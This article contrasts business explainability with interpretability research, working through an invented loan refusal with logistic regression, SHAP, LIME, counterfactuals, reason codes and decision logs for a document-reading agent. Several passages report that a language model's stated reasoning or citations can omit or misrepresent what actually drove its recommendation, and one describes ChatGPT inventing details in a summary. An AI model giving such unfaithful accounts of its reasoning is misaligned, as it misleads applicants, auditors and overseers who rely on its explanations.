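# Business explainability and interpretability research: whether explaining AI is now only a matter of design

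## Two questions that are both called explaining an AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops ways for people to understand what an AI system produced and why. Much of it grew out of a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2016. The field now serves two groups with different needs. Companies that make decisions with AI have to account for those decisions to customers, staff, auditors and regulators. Scientists want to know what a trained neural network has learned and how it arrives at an output. Both groups describe their work as explaining the AI, and they borrow each other's methods and vocabulary. Some designers, executives and founders now say that explainability is no longer a research problem but a matter of design or engineering. What they mean depends on which group's work they have in mind.

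### A refused loan

Lending shows the difference well, because people who are refused credit want reasons and lenders are handing more of the work to AI. Banks now use AI to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Mortgage lenders have begun to use agents, programs in which a language model carries out a series of steps with the help of other software. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that shorten applications and handle routine servicing. Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026) reports that an agent at the bank TD gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications.

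Take an invented applicant who asks for a car loan and gets a refusal. In the first version of the story, the lender runs a credit-scoring model on a table of data. Each row is a person and each column is an input variable, meaning one item of data such as income. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only two input variables: the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt repayments) and the number of missed payments in the past two years. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

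z = −3.0 + 0.04 × (debt-to-income ratio, in per cent) + 0.5 × (missed payments)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The applicant has a ratio of 40 per cent and one missed payment, so z is −0.9 and the probability of default is about 29 per cent. The lender refuses anyone above 20 per cent. Anyone with a calculator can check this. Without the missed payment, the probability would have been 19.8 per cent and the lender would have approved the loan. With the missed payment, the ratio would have had to fall to 27 per cent for the loan to be approved.

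A model like this is a glass-box model, meaning its form is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards body NIST, calls such models "self-interpretable", says that "the model itself is the explanation", and gives decision trees and regression models as the common examples.

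Many lenders use a less legible model, such as one that combines hundreds of decision trees over dozens of columns, and nobody can read the rule directly from it. The lender then needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Phillips and colleagues point out that such methods often require no knowledge of the model's internals, only the ability to feed it chosen inputs and collect the outputs. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), explanations in the field often come from a second, simpler model that imitates most of the opaque model's behaviour, or from estimates of how much each variable matters. SHAP and LIME, the best-known tools, perform input attribution, which gives each input variable a share of the credit for one output. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.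 For the car loan, that change might be removing the single missed payment.

In the second version, the same applicant uploads pay slips, bank statements and a letter from an employer. An agent built on a large language model reads them, queries a credit bureau, compares the results with the lender's policy and writes a memo recommending refusal because the applicant's income is irregular. A loan officer signs it. The input is now forty pages of text, and the calculation uses billions of numbers that were set in training, not chosen by a person. The memo's reasons are stated reasoning, meaning the reasons or steps that a language model writes out for its own answer. The model generated them in the same way as the rest of the memo, so they do not by themselves show what produced the recommendation.

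### Three things to ask about the refusal

An auditor, or a manager handling a complaint, will first ask what the system did. The answer is a decision record, a log of what the system received, retrieved, did and returned, with times and versions. For the scoring model, it can be one line: the applicant's two figures, the model version, the score of 29 per cent and the cut-off of 20. The agent needs a longer record that includes the documents it opened, the lender's instructions, the credit bureau's reply, the memo and the officer's approval. A good record is complete enough for a stranger to reconstruct the sequence of events. The auditor might learn from it that the agent never opened the third bank statement, but not why the model gave so much weight to a gap in the March wages.

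The applicant wants to know the grounds for the refusal. Business explainability is the practice of telling customers, staff, auditors or regulators what an AI system decided and on what grounds. MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* defines explainability as a quality that lets users understand and trust how models operate and make decisions. A good answer uses words the applicant can follow, deals with facts they can check or change, and meets the legal requirements for a refusal. The detail needed depends on who is asking. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* contrasts a developer, who may work through dashboards of hypothetical cases, with a borrower, who may need only to hear that a late payment lowered their credit score. For the car loan, the letter might cite the missed payment and the debt ratio in the first version, and an income that the lender could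 not confirm as regular in the second.

The second question, asked mostly by researchers and the engineers who build or test models, is what a trained model has learned and how it computes its outputs. Interpretability research is the scientific study of this question. For the two-variable regression, printing the formula answers it. For the language model, it is hard even to say which parts an answer should mention. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for internal features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that stand for something a person can name. One feature might stand for irregular income.

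Finding such a pattern is only a start. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the internal parts and steps that cause a model's behaviour. The work must engage with the model's internals and make causal claims based on changing something. A researcher who suspects the irregular-income feature could make a causal intervention by suppressing it, then run the same application through the model again and see whether the memo still recommends refusal. If the recommendation flips, the feature matters, though Barez and colleagues warn that showing this is a much weaker result than identifying the whole mechanism. If it does not flip, the suspicion was wrong or some other route through the network leads to the same refusal. A good answer to this third question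 correctly predicts how such experiments turn out, though few applicants would want to read it.

The question about computation is easy to overlook. codess-aus' *Explainability*, an online guide for product teams, recommends three layers of explanation: what the system did, why it chose that, and "how the model works at all". The second layer consists of the prompt, the retrieved context, the tools the agent called and its confidence. The third consists of a model card (a short fact sheet), a summary of the training data and a list of known limitations. All of these would be useful to a lender, but by the standards of interpretability research even the deepest layer is documentation, because none of this material describes the computation that turned forty pages into a refusal.

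### Two words that trade places

Authors disagree about which word goes with which question. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of 15 people from industry and academia said "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. But ten of the 15 associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also defines interpretability by a model's inner workings, but extends the term to include whether outsiders can query the model, obtain its code and retrain it.

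NIST uses the terms nearly the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, "explainability" refers to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and "interpretability" to the meaning of its output in context. By these definitions, the applicant with the refusal letter is asking for interpretability.

Researchers also define the field's scope differently. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc XAI method, alongside SHAP and LIME. Barez and colleagues do roughly the reverse, treating SHAP and LIME as a branch of interpretability that identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs. They also complain that their own field uses basic terms such as "feature" and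 "concept" inconsistently. An author's choice of term is therefore a poor guide to which question they are answering.

### Clear is one thing, accurate another

NIST's earlier report is more useful than the vocabulary around it because it separates whether an explanation is understood from whether it is accurate, which people tend to confuse. Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for explainable systems. Explanation requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whatever their quality. Meaningful requires that the intended recipient understand them. Explanation Accuracy requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. Knowledge Limits requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough. For this last principle, they give the example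 of a bird classifier that receives a photograph of an apple and should report that it finds no bird. Similarly, a lending agent should stop when it receives a pay slip in a language nobody tested.

Only the middle two matter for the dispute. Phillips and colleagues state that a system can satisfy Explanation and Meaningful without giving a correct account of how it reached its output. Suppose the agent was actually responding to a run of pharmacy payments on a bank statement, and "irregular income" was merely a plausible thing to write in a memo. The applicant fully understands the letter, spends six months collecting steadier pay slips, and reapplies without success. An explanation can just as easily be accurate but useless. If a lender sent the applicant every number in the language model, the applicant couldn't learn anything from them.

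The accuracy of an explanation, in this sense, is separate from whether the decision was right. The lender may have wrongly refused an applicant who would have repaid every instalment, and the letter may still correctly describe how it reached that decision. An accurate explanation can also be short. The NIST report cites the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which is brief for good reason and leaves out why the forecasters issued it. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the standard of accuracy to vary with the audience. In 2021 they noted that there were established measures for whether a system's decisions are correct, but that researchers were still developing measures for whether its explanations are. They also describe an ongoing disagreement among scholars over how to weigh the two virtues against each other.

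Researchers usually call the second virtue faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually did rather than just sounding right. The NIST report quotes a stricter definition from the researcher Adrian Weller, who says faithful explanations convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, since an explanation may be correct but too coarse to be informative. An example would be "The refusal followed from the documents you sent".

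### The disputed claim, in three strengths

The slogan that explainability is now a matter of design appears in articles for designers, software vendors' guidance, consultants' briefings and interviews with founders, and its various wordings mean very different things. One of the bluntest, in the codess-aus guide, is that explainability "isn't a research problem you solve once and tick off". The next sentence is about upkeep, and advises teams to design, build and maintain explanations like any other part of a product.

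The mildest form of the claim is that presenting explanations is design work. Yocco (2025), in *Beyond The Black Box*, calls explainable AI "a critical design challenge" and objects that people often frame it as a purely technical task for data scientists. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), who come from computer science, social data science and philosophy, describe explanation in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* as a design process that depends on its situation. El Oualidi and Assar (2026), in *eXplainability Design Canvas (XDC)*, describe explainability as more a design capability of the company than a technical property of its models. For example, somebody at the lender has to decide whether the refusal letter opens with the missed payment and whether the website lets the applicant try out a lower debt ratio. A person can accept all this without any view on how language models work.

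A stronger form of the claim is that existing tools suffice for ordinary business models. Writers tend to assume this more than argue it. SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, guidance for people who design business software, recommends SHAP or LIME when the underlying model lacks explainability. Yocco also treats the two tools as ready sources of reasons, and gives a hypothetical example in which SHAP shows a loan officer that low income and many recent credit enquiries pushed an application towards denial. Masood's *From explainability to control*, written for executives, is more ambitious: explainability becomes "a control architecture" that includes provenance, audit trails and the model's internal mechanisms. The claim depends on which models count as ordinary. A model that scores tabular data clearly does, but it is less clear whether the document-reading agent does, and lenders are moving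 towards agents.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the workings of large models are no longer a scientific question. The closest statement to this comes from Julius Adebayo, a founder of Guide Labs, which trains language models to be interpretable from the start. Powered by AI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from February 2026, quotes Adebayo as saying that training such models has become "an engineering problem" and is "no longer a sort of science". Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that capability and interpretability can improve together as such models grow. Adebayo was speaking of models trained to be interpretable, so the remark does not cover the lender's agent if it runs on a conventional language model. Anyone defending the strongest form of the claim has to argue separately that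 the workings of conventional models are no longer a scientific question. Barez and colleagues hold the opposite view. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow.

The three forms need different evidence. A trial in which borrowers understood their refusal letters would support only the first. The second also needs proof that the letters gave the real reasons for the model's decision and that a regulator would accept them. The third needs evidence from inside the agent's model showing which steps led to the refusal.

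## How the explanation tools used in business work

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all work by changing a model's inputs, running it again and seeing how this affects the score. They differ in which changes they make and how they summarise the results, so they can give an applicant different reasons for the same refusal even when every calculation is correct.

To compare them, suppose the car-loan lender replaces its regression with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. This model also has just two input variables, total debt and annual income. The applicant owes $18,000 and earns $30,000 a year, the model puts the risk of default at 0.60, and the lender still refuses anyone above 0.20. (The figures are as invented as the applicant.)

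### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then divide the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies it to models under the name SHAP, with the input variables as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

The calculation starts from a base value, which is the model's average prediction over all applicants. It then fixes the applicant's own figures one at a time and averages over whatever remains open. For this lender there are four predictions to collect:

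| Applicant's figures in use | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Debt only | 0.35 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The credit that debt gets depends on when it enters. If it comes first, it adds 0.15 (from 0.20 to 0.35). If it comes after income, it adds 0.30 (from 0.30 to 0.60). The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

debt = ½ × [(0.35 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.225

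income = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.60 − 0.35)] = 0.175

The shares add up to 0.40, the full rise in risk from 0.20 to 0.60. The applicant's high debt alone would raise the risk by 0.15, and low income alone would raise it by 0.10. The remaining 0.15 appears only because the two occur together, and the method splits it evenly between them.

For any number of variables, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

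F is the full set of input variables, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out variable i. The term f(S) is the prediction when only the variables in S have the applicant's values. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. With two variables, it is always ½. The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, from four with two variables to more than a billion with 30, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts designed for a particular type of model.

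Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only one satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction. An absent variable must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever the other inputs, the contribution assigned to it must not fall.

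*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorem doesn't define "absent". A model trained with an income column usually can't run without one, so someone has to choose what to substitute. It could be the incomes of all other applicants, the incomes of applicants with similar debts, or the income of a single reference applicant. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option and offer the first as a simplification. Each choice can change the middle rows of the table, and therefore the shares. Substitution can also produce combinations of values that no real applicant could have. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) therefore replace a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation together, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

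SHAP gives the lender an exact division of the gap between this applicant's score and a chosen baseline. It does not show how the trees combine debt with income, because the calculation uses only four predictions. Any other model with the same four predictions would produce the same 0.225 and 0.175, even if it worked very differently.

### LIME

LIME builds a small, readable model that imitates the large one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case and collects the large model's prediction for each. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, then fits a simple model to the weighted results. With a linear model, it looks for the line g that minimises:

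Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In this expression, f(z) is the large model's prediction for the altered copy z, and D is the distance between that copy and the original case x. The user has to choose the width σ, which determines how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The user also limits the number of terms in the line so the explanation stays short enough to read.

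For the applicant, the software might nudge debt and income up and down several thousand times and arrive at a line like this:

risk ≈ 0.60 + 0.03 × (extra debt, in thousands) − 0.02 × (extra income, in thousands)

LIME describes how the score would change if this applicant's own figures were slightly different, without comparing them to an average applicant's. An extra $1,000 of debt would add three percentage points of risk, and an extra $1,000 of income would subtract two.

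With text, the software deletes or masks words, and with images it greys out patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a combination of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes. LIME and SHAP are also closely related mathematically. Lundberg and Lee show that a particular choice of weights turns LIME's regression into a way of calculating Shapley values, a method they call Kernel SHAP. With LIME's usual weights, the contributions may not add up to the prediction.

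The line describes the model's behaviour near a single case, and it can do so poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear explanation may be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They also note that the choice of components limits what LIME can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the picture accounts for the label. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a 2022 paper by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, raises a difficulty specific to lending. The researchers want to explain why an applicant was refused rather than approved, but the nearest approved applicant may be too different from the refused one for a local line to cover both.

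### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a search through possible inputs finds two changes that would each bring the applicant's risk below the cut-off. The tree model gives a risk of 0.19 if debt is $8,000 and income is unchanged, or if income is $42,000 and debt is unchanged. LIME's linear approximation would have predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.36, wrongly indicating a refusal in both cases.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depended on facts outside the algorithm. For example: "You were refused because you owe $18,000. If you had owed $8,000, with the same income, you would have been approved." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements after automated decisions. They argue that a person can use one to understand a decision, contest it or work towards a better result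 without knowing the algorithm's internal logic.

Which change is smallest depends on the measure chosen. The debt change is smaller in dollars ($10,000 against $12,000), but the income change is smaller as a proportion (40 per cent against 56). Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than one, and that the choice of counterfactuals should take into account what the person can change.

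They also stress that these statements can be made without knowing cause and effect in the world. The explanation holds all other variables constant, but in practice other variables may change too. If the applicant reached $42,000 by changing jobs, a model that also scored length of employment might refuse the new application because the applicant had only recently started the job.

Some tools print the result as a pair of rules. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data-protection law, gives an example from a credit model. The first rule has five conditions, one of them a checking-account value of at most 0.16, and leads to "bad credit class". The second rule changes only that condition, to a value above 0.50, and leads to "good credit class". A customer would need someone to convert 0.50 into an amount of money.

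A lender can verify a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model. The result holds only for that application and the current version of the model. It does not show what the model's output would be at $9,000 of debt, or why the trees place the boundary where they do.

### From attributions to reason codes

For refusal letters, lenders usually convert the results into reason codes, which are short standard statements with a number or letter attached. FICO, the company behind one of the main US credit scores, publishes a long list of them, in which code 39 means "Serious delinquency" and code 08 means "Too many inquiries last 12 months" (FICO, 2025). The meaning of some codes depends on which credit bureau supplied the data. For example, code 04 means that the borrower has too many bank or national revolving accounts when the data comes from Equifax, but that there is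 no recent information about instalment loans when it comes from TransUnion.

Nair and colleagues describe one way to get from a model to such a list. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the variables. The scores are log-odds, the sum that a logistic regression computes before converting it to a probability. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains the remaining steps, in which the lender groups related variables into factors that a letter can name, ranks the factors by contribution and reports the largest. Lenders do not have to build all this themselves. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated diagnostic tools for credit models from seven technology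 companies, along with several open-source ones.

Suppose the lender ranks the shares from the SHAP calculation. Debt comes first, at 0.225, and income second, at 0.175. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample letters, and the checklist in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes "Excessive obligations in relation to income". That describes a ratio, but this model scores debt and income separately. The appendix warns lenders against ticking the nearest available box when it isn't the factor they used, so "Amount owed on existing debts" and "income" would be more accurate. These short labels are enough, because the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* allows a letter to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. The same commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

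The choice of reference applicant can change which reason is listed first, even when nothing about the model is hidden. The lender's old regression has weights of 0.04 on each percentage point of the debt ratio and 0.5 on each missed payment. The refused applicant has a debt ratio of 40 per cent and one missed payment. Compared with an approved applicant who has a ratio of 25 per cent and no missed payments, the debt ratio accounts for 0.6 of the difference and the missed payment for 0.5, so the letter lists debt first. If the approved applicant's ratio is 30 per cent instead, debt accounts for only 0.4, and the letter lists the missed payment first.

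Sudjianto and Burakov measured this effect on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with those narrow passers whose records were most like the applicant's. Changing only the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants. In the most pronounced case, the applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with the broad sample, late payment was by far the largest factor and revolving credit use contributed almost nothing. Everyone in the more similar group had also paid late, but on average they were using much less of their credit, so revolving credit use became the leading reason. The CFPB's commentary doesn't require any single method, and allows comparison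 either with applicants at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

Ranking by Shapley value can also leave a useful reason off the letter. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were a clerical error, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

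A properly chosen reason code identifies a factor that ranked highly under a particular method and reference. It does not show how much the factor contributed or how factors combined. For example, an applicant learns that debt counted against them, but not that $8,000 of debt would have been low enough. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) attributes the imprecision to the fact that such reasons originated in law rather than computer science.

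### When a language model writes the memo

These tools are poorly suited to a system like the document-reading agent. LIME can handle text if the model returns a number, such as the probability that a message belongs to a category. The agent returns a memo, so someone would first have to turn that into a number, perhaps the share of repeated runs that recommend refusal. The model would then have to process 5,000 altered copies of a forty-page application, or 200,000 pages. The result would be weights for a handful of words, such as "March", from which few people would learn anything.

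Removing whole documents is easier, since five documents give only 32 combinations. But removing the pay slips changes the application itself, and the agent might request them instead of deciding from the remaining documents.

Products built on language models therefore lean on records and text. A decision record for the refusal might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Received application; model version 6.1, lending policy version 14 |
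| 10:02:14 | Opened pay slips for January to March |
| 10:02:31 | Searched policy for "irregular income"; search returned clauses 4.2 and 7.1 |
| 10:02:40 | Queried credit bureau; reply listed one missed payment |
| 10:02:58 | Returned memo recommending refusal; cited clause 4.2 and the March pay slip |
| 11:47:05 | Loan officer approved the refusal |

The entry at 10:02:31 is a retrieval log. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a store of documents and add the best matches to the model's input. The log shows which passages were available to the model. If an outdated clause appears there, the lender has found a fault in the search or the document store without knowing anything about the model. The log doesn't show whether the model would have written the same memo without clause 7.1.

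The citations at 10:02:58 let the loan officer open the March pay slip and confirm that the wages are missing. This shows that a real document supports the memo's statement. But the pay slip may not have led to the recommendation, because a language model can produce a suitable citation for a conclusion that depended on something else. Some products even add their citations afterwards, using separate software that matches finished sentences to documents.

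Stated reasoning comes closest in form to what the applicant wants. Moshkovitz and colleagues call it chain-of-thought and list it among post-hoc methods. A reviewer can check whether the steps apply the right clause and whether the arithmetic is correct. The steps may also influence the result, since the model generates each new word from the text so far, including its own. But they may still omit considerations that decided the matter, and researchers have documented cases in which they left out something that had changed the answer.

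An auditor can use the complete record to run experiments as well as to reconstruct events. For example, the auditor can take out clause 4.2, run the same version on the same documents 20 times, and count how often the memo still recommends refusal. Repetition is necessary because language models often choose among likely words at random. If the refusals stop, the recommendation depended on the clause. This is a counterfactual test of the whole system and, like the tests on the tree model, it does not examine the internal computation.

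SAP's design guidance recommends that explanations cover what happened, why, how, and what if, in that order. The agent's record covers what happened, and running the agent repeatedly on altered documents can help answer what-if questions. For why and how, the applicant mostly has to rely on text that the model wrote.

### What the tools are good for

Engineers use these methods a good deal before any customer sees an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of them, and 71 per cent had used some form of input attribution. The most common aims included understanding patterns in data (59 per cent) and debugging models (53 per cent), and only 9 per cent mentioned compliance with regulations. About three-quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly, although people who had found them useful may have been more willing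 to answer.

These tools can reveal leaked variables, which contain information that is in the training data but won't exist when the model has to make real decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. A lender might make the same mistake by including the date of the collections department's first call, which stays empty unless the borrower falls behind. The model would score very well in testing but fail in use. An engineer who sees that column at the top of one attribution after another will spot the problem quickly, without having to understand the rest of the model.

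Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism category. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57 per cent on a new set of web pages about the two subjects. The researchers then recruited people online with no background in machine learning, showed them LIME's output and asked them to mark words for removal. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the resulting classifiers did much better on the new pages.

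In another experiment, they deliberately trained a flawed image classifier, using 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted it to work in the real world. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier.

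With tabular data, the lender and the applicant can also check a reason without knowing how several hundred trees produced the risk of 0.60. Each column has a fixed meaning, so the lender can replace $18,000 with $8,000 and confirm that the risk falls to 0.19. The applicant can compare the $18,000 with their own statements and dispute it if it includes a loan they have already paid off.

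## The case that explainability is now a matter of design

For a single refusal, the car-loan lender can now produce two Shapley values, a LIME explanation, two counterfactuals and several reason codes, which is more than it can use. All of them may be calculated correctly, but no formula determines which one belongs in the letter. People who regard explainability as a matter of design start from the need to make that choice.

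They reason roughly as follows. An explanation is for someone, and what that person needs depends on the decision in front of them. The applicant has to decide whether to pay off debt, dispute a figure or try another lender, while the loan officer has to decide whether to sign. Techniques for getting reasons out of a model already exist. Success therefore depends on whom the lender tells, what it tells them, when and in what form, and on whether anyone planned the logging before launch. In Goji Labs' *Explainable AI*, the product agency calls the task "fundamentally a UX and product design challenge, not an accuracy or architecture one". (UX is short for user experience.)

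### Designing the refusal screen

Yocco, a UX researcher at the software company ServiceNow, offers designers several patterns. The simplest is a "because" statement, one plain sentence giving the most influential reason, such as "We refused this application because you owe $18,000". A what-if tool lets the applicant adjust debt and income to see when the decision changes. A push-and-pull chart has bars for the factors that raised the score and those that lowered it. Yocco would show the sentence first and put the rest behind a link, because showing every variable at once overwhelms people and can reduce their trust.

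Much of the advice concerns research with users. Yocco suggests asking people to draw how they think a system works, which often reveals misconceptions. For example, someone may be sure that a recommendation service uses only their own viewing history, when it also uses the time of day and the habits of similar viewers. Research can also show that loan applicants mostly want to know what the company did with their data, while the team is debating how to word a refusal. Once there is a prototype, researchers ask people to explain the reason for a result in their own words and to show what they would do to get a different one.

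IBM's design guidance is that users should always be able to ask, in the interface, why the AI is doing something, and that there should be a record of its decision processes that others can verify. In IBM's example, hotel guests can ask an in-room assistant why it recommended a place and which data it used. IBM also says that a system should not be on the market if the firm cannot explain what went into the algorithm's recommendations. How strict this rule is depends on what counts as explaining. A list of the forty pages that the lending agent read might be enough. If IBM meant an account of the computation, the rule would keep most products built on large language models off the market.

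The codess-aus guide is more relaxed, telling teams they "don't need a PhD in interpretability" as long as they are honest about what they can show. It suggests features a team could release within a quarter, including links from each answer to its source documents and an audit log that customers can open.

### Fitting the explanation to the person

Academic researchers have worked the same idea out in more detail. Dhar and colleagues write that explanations are "always for someone, about something", and they organise the work around who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. They sort the people into four groups, which the car lender would fill like this:

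| Group | At the car lender | Purpose | Forms that tend to suit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers who train the scoring model | Find and fix faults | Numbers, interactive tools |
| Operators | Loan officers | Decide whether to follow a recommendation | Charts and tools they can read quickly |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance staff | Check fairness and compliance | A mixture, with documentation |
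| Subjects | Applicants | Understand or contest a decision | Plain language, counterfactuals |

Dhar and colleagues address the "what" by comparing methods on four scales: whether a method covers one case or the whole model, whether it deals with behaviour or internal mechanisms, how much access to the model it requires, and how much time and computing it needs.

Their worked example is an imaginary hospital model that estimates the risk that a patient with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The user is a clinician with little time and limited knowledge of machine learning, and the hospital has little money for explanation software. Given those constraints, the designers choose SHAP and present its results as a ranked bar chart with a one-sentence summary. The chart shows values of 0.24 for a recent emergency admission, 0.18 for low sodium and 0.15 for high blood pressure.

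Dhar and colleagues then criticise their own design, which treats the clinician as the audience and leaves out the patient. A factor such as earlier hospital stays may partly reflect a patient's poverty, yet in the chart it looks like a neutral medical fact. They therefore want the hospital to log when clinicians consult an explanation and give them a way to report confusing ones.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) deals with the harder case in which nobody outside the supplier can inspect the model. Ehsan and Riedl describe asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It got their names wrong by making them up, which they spotted at once, but it also added a third dimension to their two-dimensional framework, which Ehsan nearly missed. They could not open the model to see where it was likely to invent things. They doubt that access would help most users, and ask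 what a student could do with knowing what activates neuron 2142. They judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what a person can do with it.

One of their proposals, social transparency, is to attach a note to an AI's output recording who did what with it, when and why. They imagine a salesperson, Aziz, whose pricing tool recommends a price and shows the main factors behind it. Aziz makes the bid and the client turns it down. The outcome might have been different if Aziz had known that more than 65 per cent of colleagues had rejected the tool's prices, or that a director had sold the same product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. None of this was in the model, so even a perfect explanation of its computation would have left it out. At the car lender, a similar note might show the loan officer that colleagues had overturned most of the month's "irregular income" refusals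 for seasonal workers.

Ehsan and Riedl also suggest probing a closed model from outside. Software can break a user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check, and wrong answers to those are a sign that the main answer may be wrong too. Another proposal, "seamful" design, deliberately shows users the gaps between the conditions developers assumed and those of actual use. They compare it to a map of the WiFi dead zones in a house. A design team lists what could go wrong after launch, works out what it would have to do to cause each failure, and then decides which gaps to show. The car lender might warn its officers that nobody had tested the agent on handwritten pay slips.

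### Records, owners and review

For managers and auditors, the refusal screen matters less than the arrangements behind it. Masood, writing for the technology company UST, tells executives to classify their AI systems by the explanations each will require, then set minimum controls for each level of risk. A conventional scoring model may need input attribution, a bias review and a way to tell applicants what would change the decision. If a system retrieves documents, staff should be able to repeat the search from its logs. An agent needs a full record of its actions and policy checks on what it may do. Masood also wants tests of whether a retrieved source or a tool call materially changed the answer. The questions Masood gives executives to ask before approving a system include "What evidence will survive an audit or incident review?"

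Companies often lack the evidence to explain an AI-assisted decision because nobody collected it. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that such a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, spread over several organisations. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Suppose the applicant complains in October about a refusal in March, and the supplier replaced the model in June. If the lender kept only the application and the memo, it may be unable to establish which configuration produced the refusal. Better methods for interpreting neural networks would not help if no copy of the old model remains. The advice to plan the logging before launch therefore seems sound.

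Few companies seem to have made much progress on explainability. McKinsey's *Building AI trust* cites a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce that risk. McKinsey wants designers, engineers and compliance staff to work on explanations together while a product is still an idea.

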